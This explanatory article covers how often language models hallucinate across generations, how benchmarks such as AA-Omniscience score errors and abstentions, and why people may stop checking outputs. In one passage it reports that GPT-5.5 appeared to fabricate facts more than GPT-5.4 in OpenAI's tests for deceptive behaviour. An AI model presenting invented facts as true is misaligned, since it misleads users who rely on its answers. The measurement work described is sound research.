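# Hallucination rates across generations of language models, and whether people keep checking

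## What a hallucination is and what it means to rely on a model too much

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Suppose a user asks a model for ten facts about an old railway bridge. Nine are right, including the length, the engineer and the year it opened. The tenth names a ship that struck the bridge in 1911, but no ship ever did. That sentence has the same tone and level of detail as the other nine. A user who looks up the first three facts will find them correct and may well stop checking.

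How often models hallucinate has changed from one version to the next. Whether people notice these errors is a separate question. Psychologists were studying similar problems in people who monitor machines long before chatbots existed.

### False about the world, or false to a document

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines hallucinations in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". As an example, it describes how its staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition that includes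 misleading as well as inaccurate information, provided the model presents it as factual. Under this definition, a model that writes a short story or labels a guess as a guess is not hallucinating.

Many tasks come with a document, and a model's statement can then also go wrong by contradicting that document or having no basis in it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a user supplies an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. Contradicting the source in this way is usually called an intrinsic hallucination. The second example is the sentence "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885". No such animal existed, and an invention like this, which the supplied text neither supports nor refutes, is called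 an extrinsic hallucination.

Researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. If a summary includes an invented detail on a point the article never mentions, that detail is extrinsic under the taxonomy's wording, because the article neither supports nor refutes it. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, follow a newer usage in which anything unsupported by the supplied text is intrinsic, and "extrinsic" covers only claims that lack support in what the model should have learned in training. OpenAI made nearly the same distinction in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using "closed-domain" for material the model adds to a given text and "open-domain" for false claims about the world made without reference to any text. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates first has to find out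 which kinds of hallucination the researchers counted.

An unsupported statement can still be true, as when the summary of the vaccine article correctly names a manufacturer that the article never mentions. Agnimo and colleagues count this as a hallucination when the task is to stay faithful to a text, and they reserve "factuality" for agreement with the real world. The distinction matters because it affects how readers check a claim. They can check a summary by opening the article, but to check whether a ship struck a bridge in 1911, they have to find evidence elsewhere and may not know where to look.

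### Models and the ways they answer

Developers build a language model by training a program to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, then training it to produce answers that human raters prefer. A model generation is one step in a developer's series of models. For example, GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer.

A model answers closed-book when it works only from what it learned in training. With search, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches text from the web or a collection of files and draws on it to answer. Search gives the model text that its answer should match, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that legal research tools built on search still hallucinate.

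A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI therefore sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. A model can make fewer errors because it answers more questions correctly or because it abstains more often instead of guessing. The way a test scores abstentions strongly affects which models look good.

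### One lawyer and one citation

Most of the words for what people do with a machine's output are older than language models, and writers use them loosely, so it helps to keep to one example. A lawyer asks a model for a precedent, and the model returns the name of a case, a court, a year and a sentence on what the judge held.

Reliance is something a person does, such as a lawyer putting a case the model cited in her brief. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from trust, which is a state of mind. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on a tool to save time or lighten their workload. A lawyer close to a deadline can file the model's citation even if she distrusts the model.

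Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or handing over a task that one should have kept, and they add that it is typically unintentional. Under the first half of this definition, a lawyer who files a model's citation without checking it has over-relied if the case does not exist, but a colleague who does the same and happens to get a real case has not. Researchers measuring over-reliance in this sense therefore have to look at what people do with outputs already known to be wrong.

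Complacency is a pattern across many uses of a model. After two hundred good citations, a lawyer looks up only one in twenty. Her checking rate, the share of outputs she verifies before using them, is now lower than it should be given the model's real failure rate and the stakes of a court filing. She can be complacent for a year without encountering an invented case. Checking less is not always complacent, since someone who uses a model to suggest films can reasonably verify nothing.

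Automation bias means following a machine instead of other available evidence. Suppose the lawyer does check, finds nothing under that name in her usual legal database, and decides that the database must be incomplete. The same bias can occur when the model finds nothing wrong. She runs her opponent's brief through the model, it flags no problems, and she skips a paragraph whose weakness she would have spotted had she read it. Bengio and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any tendency to rely on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny, which would include complacency. The narrow sense seems more useful because the remedies differ. A complacent lawyer needs a reason to check, whereas a lawyer with automation bias has already checked and explained away what she found.

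Lawyers have submitted AI-invented material in many real cases. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about such content. It includes *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in a New York federal court in June 2023, in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT and the case law was fabricated. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported on a Delaware brief that contained invented authorities. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. By his account, the problem was a lack of time, and not necessarily trust in the model.

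Charlotin's database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill gives the database's own count for 10 October 2026 as 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. These numbers cannot show whether models now invent more cases or fewer, because the count rises when more lawyers use models or more judges look for fakes, and it includes only the fakes that somebody caught.

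Hallucinations are also unusually easy to catch in court filings. A cited case either exists or it doesn't, and the other side has every incentive to look it up, whereas the person reading about the railway bridge has no opponent checking the claims. UNC Law Library records that at least one US state has amended its court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

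### Use, misuse and disuse

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and there are widely used terms for both. In a 1997 review of how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined "use" as an operator voluntarily switching the automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing it.

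*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives good examples of misuse and disuse. In the example of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected the automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

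False alarms are the common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. They trace many false alarms to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs. If fires are very rare, even a good fire alarm will mostly ring when there is no fire, and people learn to ignore it. Their fourth term, abuse, is for designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for how people will then perform, leaving the operator with whatever the automation does not cover.

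Ibrahim and colleagues map over-reliance and under-reliance on language models directly onto misuse and disuse. A lawyer who gives up on a mostly accurate research tool after one bad citation also loses its benefits, as does one who spends longer verifying each answer than she would have spent doing the research herself. Any measure that makes people check more has to be judged against these losses.

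### Fewer errors, and perhaps fewer checks

The harm a model's errors cause depends on how many errors it makes and how many of them people catch before acting. To catch an error, a person has to check the output that contains it, and the check has to find it. The catch probability is the chance that checking a wrong output reveals the error. An uncaught error is a wrong output that someone accepts and uses, whether or not they checked it.

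Developers mostly work on reducing the number of errors a model makes. If people kept checking exactly as before, halving a model's errors would also halve the number that go uncaught. But someone who encounters fewer errors has less reason to check, and may check less carefully when she does. In that case, uncaught errors would fall by less than half, and they would rise if the share of errors people miss more than doubled.

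OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users build up trust on subjects they know something about. They may then carry that trust over to subjects they don't know, where they are less able to notice mistakes. The report also predicted that users would challenge or verify answers less as mistakes became harder to spot and general trust grew, but it gave no figures for how much less.

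The worry was forty years old by then. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system still leave them every task the designers don't know how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

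Taking over requires skill that fades without use. An operator who has only monitored a process for months may overcorrect when he takes the controls, making it swing around its target. When something has already gone wrong, he needs to be more skilled than average but is likely to be less skilled. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on the knowledge of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would lack that knowledge.

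Her argument about watching comes closest to the case of the ten facts. Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators "will not monitor the automatics effectively" once the system has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to judge whether its decisions were good, when he can decide only whether they look acceptable.

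Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. She
 considered it good for a person's performance to degrade gradually, but hazardous for a machine's, because nobody notices the decline in time. She advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting it. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

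Not all of this applies to language models. The half-hour limit came from laboratory studies of people watching for rare signals, which is a different task from reading a chatbot's answer. Chatbot users also usually have more than a few seconds to act. Bainbridge thought that people free of time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, and most users could look up the ship if they chose to. Her advice that machines should fail obviously is still relevant, because hallucinations are not obvious failures. But she cited no study for the claim that matters most here, that a long record of good service is enough to make people poor monitors.

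## How error rates are measured, and why one model can score both well and badly

Published error rates for a single model can differ several times over. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions in one well-known test, but its "hallucination rate" on the same test is about 57%. Both figures are right, because the first divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions and the second divides it by a smaller total.

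### Five rates from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, built the AA-Omniscience test to measure models' factual recall without outside sources and whether they abstain when they lack the answer. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. A reply that the model is not certain without looking it up is graded as not attempted, which is an abstention.

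Let C be the number of correct answers, P the partially correct ones, W the wrong ones and A the abstentions, with N the total of all four. The rates are then:

- Accuracy = C / N
- Overall error rate = W / N
- Conditional hallucination rate = W / (P + W + A)
- Error rate among answers given = W / (C + P + W)
- Net score = 100 × (C − W) / N

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, the net score and the conditional rate, which it simply calls the "hallucination rate". The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that scores zero gets as many questions wrong as right. Readers can get the overall error rate by subtracting the net score from the accuracy.

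The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. That is about 2,370 correct answers, 360 wrong ones, and 270 that were partially correct or abstentions. The wrong answers are 12% of all the questions, but 57% of the 630 that the model did not get right. Because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers, the second percentage could actually be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

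Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives it a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 48%, ten points below its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon therefore answers about 1,440 questions correctly and 60 wrongly. The remaining 1,500 are nearly all abstentions or partial answers. Its conditional rate is 60 out of 1,560, or 4%.

Carbon's rates depend on its reasoning setting. At medium reasoning, it has the lowest conditional rate on the leaderboard, also 4%. Its overall error rate therefore cannot be above 4%, and is about 2% if Carbon gets about 49% of the questions right, close to Argon's share. At high reasoning, its accuracy is 58% and its conditional rate is 11%, so it gets 4 or 5 questions in every hundred wrong.

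| Model and setting | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Conditional hallucination rate | Error rate among answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 11% | about 7% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | about 4% | 46 |

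The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the column for answers given excludes partially correct answers. Fable 5.2 has a higher conditional rate than Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, but gives fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer on which it has to guess or abstain.

### Which number matters to whom

Someone reading a model's answers needs to know what share of them are wrong, and should decide how often to check based on that rate. Abstentions are left out because they cannot mislead her. On questions as hard as these, about one in eight answers from Fable 5.2 is wrong, compared with about one in 25 from Argon.

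A company that sends a model 10,000 such questions and acts on every answer should look at the overall error rate. The company would get about 1,200 wrong answers from Fable 5.2 and 200 from Argon. Fable 5.2 would also leave up to 900 questions that the company would have to answer some other way, and Argon would leave about 5,000.

The conditional rate matters most to people working near the limits of a model's knowledge, such as a lawyer looking for a precedent on an obscure point. If the model can't supply a real one, the conditional rate is the nearest published figure to the chance that it will make one up. The rate is also useful to engineers, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can search the web instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low conditional rates may suit that kind of work.

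The conditional rate, which is the share of questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly, is a poor guide to how many of its answers are wrong. In the first results from AA-Omniscience, in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a conditional rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%. GPT-5's conditional rate was about three times Haiku's, but similar shares of their answers were wrong, about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku, leaving partial answers aside. Haiku gave wrong answers to 26% of the 84% of questions it failed to get right, or about 22% of all questions, which is more than it answered correctly. A model with a high conditional rate can also score well on other measures. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview that month, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked it first for both accuracy and net score, with a conditional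 rate of 88%.

A very small model can also do well on the conditional rate. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. It has roughly 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Small models tend to answer few questions correctly, but this one abstains or gives a partial answer on 92% of the questions it doesn't get right.

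The net score combines knowledge and restraint in one number by giving correct and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model abstaining on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The equal weights also won't suit everyone. Suppose a wrong answer harms a user k times as much as a correct one helps her, and an abstention does neither. Fable 5.2 then scores 79 − 12k for her and Argon 48 − 2k, which are equal when k is about 3. Someone looking up film trivia probably has a lower k and should prefer Fable 5.2, but a lawyer who risks a sanction for one invented case has a much higher k and should prefer Argon.

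Artificial Analysis uses different weights in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index, and the "non-hallucination rate", which is one minus the conditional rate, counts for another 5%. With those weights, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning each earn about 10 of the 15 available points, although their net scores are 13 points apart.

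### Single claims and whole answers

Each question in AA-Omniscience has one short answer, but most chatbot replies contain many claims. The reply about the railway bridge contained ten, one of them false. Its error rate is 10% if each claim is counted separately, but 100% if a single false claim makes the whole reply an error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document published with the model, reports errors both per claim and per response. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be factually correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this gap arises because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims in each response.

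If errors are independent and each of the n claims in a response has a probability p of being false, the chance that the response contains at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose an older model gets 2% of its claims wrong and makes 10 claims per response. The chance of an error in a response is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. If a newer model gets 1.5% of its claims wrong but makes 13 per response, the chance is 1 − 0.985^13, or 17.8%. The newer model's error rate per claim is a quarter lower, but its share of responses with an error is less than 3% lower.

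Errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, employer and publications all wrong. False claims then bunch up in fewer responses, so the share of responses with an error is lower than the formula gives. With 2% of claims false and 10 claims per response, that share could range from 2%, if each response is either all true or all false, to 20%, if no response contains more than one false claim. Bunched errors may be easier for the reader to deal with, since finding one is a reason to doubt the rest.

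OpenAI's 23% figure is also hard to interpret. If more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, making them 23% more likely to be correct would put the rate above 100%. So either no more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims in these conversations were correct, or OpenAI means that false claims became 23% less common.

The best unit for measuring errors depends on how the user will use the reply. The error rate per claim matters to someone who takes one date from a long answer, while the rate per document matters to a lawyer who files a whole brief. Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, scores a piece of legal work as zero if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

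### What the main tests contain

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered most of them incorrectly while OpenAI was assembling the set. A model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers at Google later found wrong reference answers, near-duplicates and an uneven spread of topics in the set. In 2025 they published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions with revised grading instructions.

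PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI has reported the accuracy and hallucination rates of several models on it. The company has kept the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

An automated agent writes the questions in AA-Omniscience from authoritative publications. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The agent rewrites or discards ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so it was rewritten to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Models have no search or other tools, and they are told to answer only if confident, because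 abstaining is better than being wrong.

Other tests supply a document. Vectara, which builds search-based AI systems, has models summarise a text using only what is in it. A classifier that Vectara trained for the purpose then judges whether the text supports each summary, and the published rate is the share of summaries that fail. A summary can fail for adding a true detail that isn't in the text, such as the vaccine's manufacturer in the earlier example.

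Google's FACTS began in 2024 as a test of this kind, with user requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Several models grade the responses, first rejecting any that don't properly address the request. Without that step, a model could score well with one sentence too vague to be wrong. Google has since added parts for closed-book questions, search and questions about images.

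OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 come from real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. These conversations are closer to everyday use than quiz questions are, but the set includes only errors that a user noticed and reported. If newer models make errors that are harder to spot, the set will contain too few of them.

OpenAI's choice of conversations may also favour the newer model. Each was included because an older model failed on it. A new model with as many gaps in its knowledge, but different ones, would probably get some of those cases right, and the set would leave out cases where only the new model fails. The size of this effect depends on how many of the flags came from users of GPT-5.4 itself.

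A second measure in the same system card suggests the opposite. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for several kinds of deceptive behaviour, using prompts chosen to represent ordinary ChatGPT use, the model appeared to fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that its method of removing personal details creates false positives in this test and may affect the two models differently. The company is still investigating, so it is not clear from the card whether GPT-5.5 makes things up more or less often than GPT-5.4 in ordinary use.

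### Hard questions and everyday ones

Most of these tests are hard on purpose. Test makers remove questions that nearly every model gets right, because those questions cannot separate good models from better ones. Artificial Analysis' announcement of *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly "when given a difficult question". This does not mean that most of a chatbot's everyday answers were false in November 2025.

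The choice of questions can change a model's scores even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. The test maker then removes 30 questions that every model gets right, which leaves the model with 30 correct answers out of 70. Its accuracy drops from 60% to 43%, its overall error rate rises from 20% to 29%, and its net score falls from 40 to 14. Only the conditional rate stays the same, at 50%, because it excludes correct answers.

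If one in ten of a user's everyday questions were as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, and Fable 5.2 always got the others right, its overall error rate for that user would be 1.2% instead of 12%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real proportion surely varies a great deal between users such as a student revising for an exam and a tax adviser.

Everyday use also differs from the test in other ways. Many chatbots can search the web, which should help with questions like these. But few users tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident. Without that instruction, a model may guess more often than it does in the test, so the conditional rate in everyday use could be higher than the published one.

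### When the test itself changes

Comparing models over time requires the same questions and the same grader, but neither stays the same for long. In October 2026, the original AA-Omniscience benchmark was replaced with version 1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones, reducing the total from 6,000 to 3,000. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and says most models score lower on the new one because the questions changed.

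The model used to grade AA-Omniscience has changed at least twice. Jackson and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. By the summer of 2026 the grader was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and in August Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to GPT-5.6 Luna. The company replaced the graders of two other tests in the same update. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, though one gained 2.7 points. Those figures reflect the whole update, so they don't isolate the effect on AA-Omniscience.

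Vectara made a bigger change to its test in 2025. The original used about a thousand short documents, mostly news stories, and the best models had come to hallucinate in only about one summary in a hundred. The new test has more than 7,000 texts, many of them much longer, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Models generally have higher hallucination rates on it. A chart that joined the two series would show rates jumping in late 2025 because the texts had changed.

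When a test changes, old models can be run again on the new version so that their scores can be compared with those of newer models. Artificial Analysis has done this for AA-Omniscience and shows the scores on both versions side by side. OpenAI's system cards also give new figures for earlier models, but these figures are for the latest versions of those models. OpenAI notes that they may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch.

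Scores from different versions of a benchmark can sometimes still be usefully compared if we know whether the change tends to raise or lower them. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score on the original AA-Omniscience in the paper by Jackson and colleagues, at 4.8. Fable 5.2 scores 67 on version 1.1, where most models score lower than they did on the original. The 62-point difference therefore probably understates how much the best score has improved.

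## What has happened to error rates from one generation to the next

Language models are wrong much less often than they were in 2021, but some new models have made more errors than the ones they replaced. Others made fewer errors mainly because they declined to answer more often. Rates from different tests can't be combined into a single trend, so it is safest to compare models on the same test.

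### The first models

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested GPT-3 and other models on 817 questions. They chose questions that many people get wrong because of a popular myth, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, although they did better on most other tests.

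Part of this result comes from the scoring. A reply such as "I have no comment" counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false, and the smaller models gave uninformative replies more often. While writing the questions, Lin and colleagues also dropped many that GPT-3 answered correctly, which makes GPT-3 look worse than it would on a random sample of myths. But other model families showed the same pattern, even though the questions weren't chosen to make those models fail.

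The pattern did not last. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions after basic training, but much better after further training on human feedback. On OpenAI's own factual questions, which were designed to draw wrong answers from models, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5.

### The rise with o3 and o4-mini

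In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, the company's private set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1.

Accuracy on the same questions was 47% for o1, 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini. If all these figures are shares of the full set, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of the questions, compared with only 8% for o3. So o3 recalled more facts about people than o1 but also guessed far more often. The smaller o4-mini recalled fewer facts than o1 and guessed more.

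The following month, the *New York Times* ran an article by Metz and Weise headlined *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*. It cited the PersonQA figures and others from SimpleQA, on which o3 was wrong 51% of the time, o4-mini 79% and o1 44%. The headline was right about these models, and a later test that OpenAI had no part in, the AA-Omniscience leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, gave the same result. On its 6,000 questions, o1 gave about 2,080 right answers and 2,710 wrong ones, while o3 gave about 2,300 right and 3,220 wrong. That is more than two extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

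Whether GPT-5 reversed the rise in August 2025 depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and with web search available, the share of responses with a major factual error was 78% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for o3. On AA-Omniscience, which asks hard questions without web search, the overall error rate fell only from 54% for o3 to 49% for GPT-5, still above o1's 45%.

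### OpenAI's models on one set of questions

AA-Omniscience is the best source for tracking models over a longer period, because Artificial Analysis has tested old and new models on the same questions. The table shows results for OpenAI's main models on the original version of the test, from oldest to newest. The conditional hallucination rate leaves out questions the model got right, and the last column leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers.

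| Model and setting | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Overall error rate | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20% | 38% | 30% | 61% |
| o1 | 35% | 69% | 45% | 57% |
| o3 | 38% | 87% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 82% | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 51% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 80% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | about 86% | about 37% | about 39% |
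| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | about 58% | 92% | about 39% | about 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | about 62% | 51% | about 19% | about 24% |

The first six rows come from the leaderboard as of March 2026. By April, Jackson and colleagues had added GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. Those figures imply an overall error rate of 37%.

The last two rows are based on the assumption that GPT-6 Astra had a net score of about 43 at its maximum reasoning setting. It scored 43 and 44 at the two settings just below that, according to the September leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives conditional rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for Astra, and an increase in accuracy of 4 points. With a net score of 43, Astra would have answered about 62% of the questions correctly and 19% wrongly, and the figures for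 Sol follow from that. A different assumption would change both error rates, but Astra would still have given about half as many wrong answers as Sol.

The conditional and overall error rates moved in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the conditional rate rose from 80% to about 86%, but the overall rate fell from 45% to about 37% because GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly and had far fewer left to get wrong. From o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the conditional rate rose by 23 points while the overall rate fell by about 6.

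GPT-5.1 is the exception in the middle of the table. Out of 6,000 questions, it answered about 180 fewer correctly than GPT-5 did, but it gave about 1,000 fewer wrong answers because it abstained far more often. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked it second on net score, behind Claude 4.1 Opus, when the test launched in November 2025. GPT-5.2, released a month after GPT-5.1, gave about 370 more correct answers than GPT-5.1 and about 770 more wrong ones, which brought the overall error rate most of the way back to GPT-5's.

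Some of that jump comes from the reasoning setting used for each model. At medium reasoning, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 38%, close to GPT-5.1's, and an overall error rate of 38%, 7 points lower than at its highest setting. A buyer comparing generations could get a different answer by picking a different setting, and most people using a chatbot don't know which one they are on.

The first row shows how a low overall error rate can mislead. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave wrong answers to only 30% of the questions, a lower share than any later model in the table until Astra. But it left half the questions unanswered or only partly answered, and it got three in five of the rest wrong. The last column, the share of given answers that were wrong, matters more to someone reading the answers. That share fell fairly steadily, apart from small rises with o3 and GPT-5.2, to about one in four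 with Astra.

OpenAI can also change a model without changing its name. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 24% of the questions correctly and 45% wrongly. The November version's accuracy was 4 points lower, but it gave a third fewer wrong answers.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's models show the clearest case of fewer errors without more knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered just over 3,300 of the 6,000 questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro got about 2,400 of the rest wrong and abstained or gave a partial answer on 240. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 1,340 wrong and abstained or gave a partial answer on about as many. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, accuracy rose by 17 points and the conditional rate rose from 87% to 91%, but the overall error rate fell from 53% to 40%.

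The table gives both developers' models on the original test.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Overall error rate | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 91% | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 28% | 39% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 22% | 29% | 22% | 50% |
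| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (reasoning) | 32% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 40% | 46% | 28% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46% | 61% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | about 62% | about 24% | about 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 64% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

Anthropic's models started out more cautious. In these tables, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet had lower conditional rates than every OpenAI and Google model of the same period except GPT-4o. Accuracy and the conditional rate both fell from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, then rose in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These changes cancelled out almost exactly, so half the answers each model gave were wrong. On this test, Claude 4 Sonnet's answers were no more likely to be right than those of the other two models, although a user who noticed it declining more questions might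 have assumed they were.

The share of given answers that were wrong then fell to about 41% with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and to about 28% with Opus 5. Most of the improvement up to Opus 5 came from greater knowledge. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, accuracy rose by about 15 points while the conditional rate barely changed.

Fable 5 continued in the same direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a net score of 40 on its release in June, 7 points ahead of the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attributed most of the lead to higher accuracy. Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a rise in accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2% and a rise in the conditional rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. These changes cancelled out, so the net score was level with Fable 5's. The 9-point rise in the conditional rate corresponds to an increase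 of less than 2 points in the overall error rate.

Scores for Fable models also partly reflect answers from an Opus model, because Anthropic's service sends it the messages that safety checks flag. In Artificial Analysis's June tests, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the whole Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions in tests such as AA-Omniscience.

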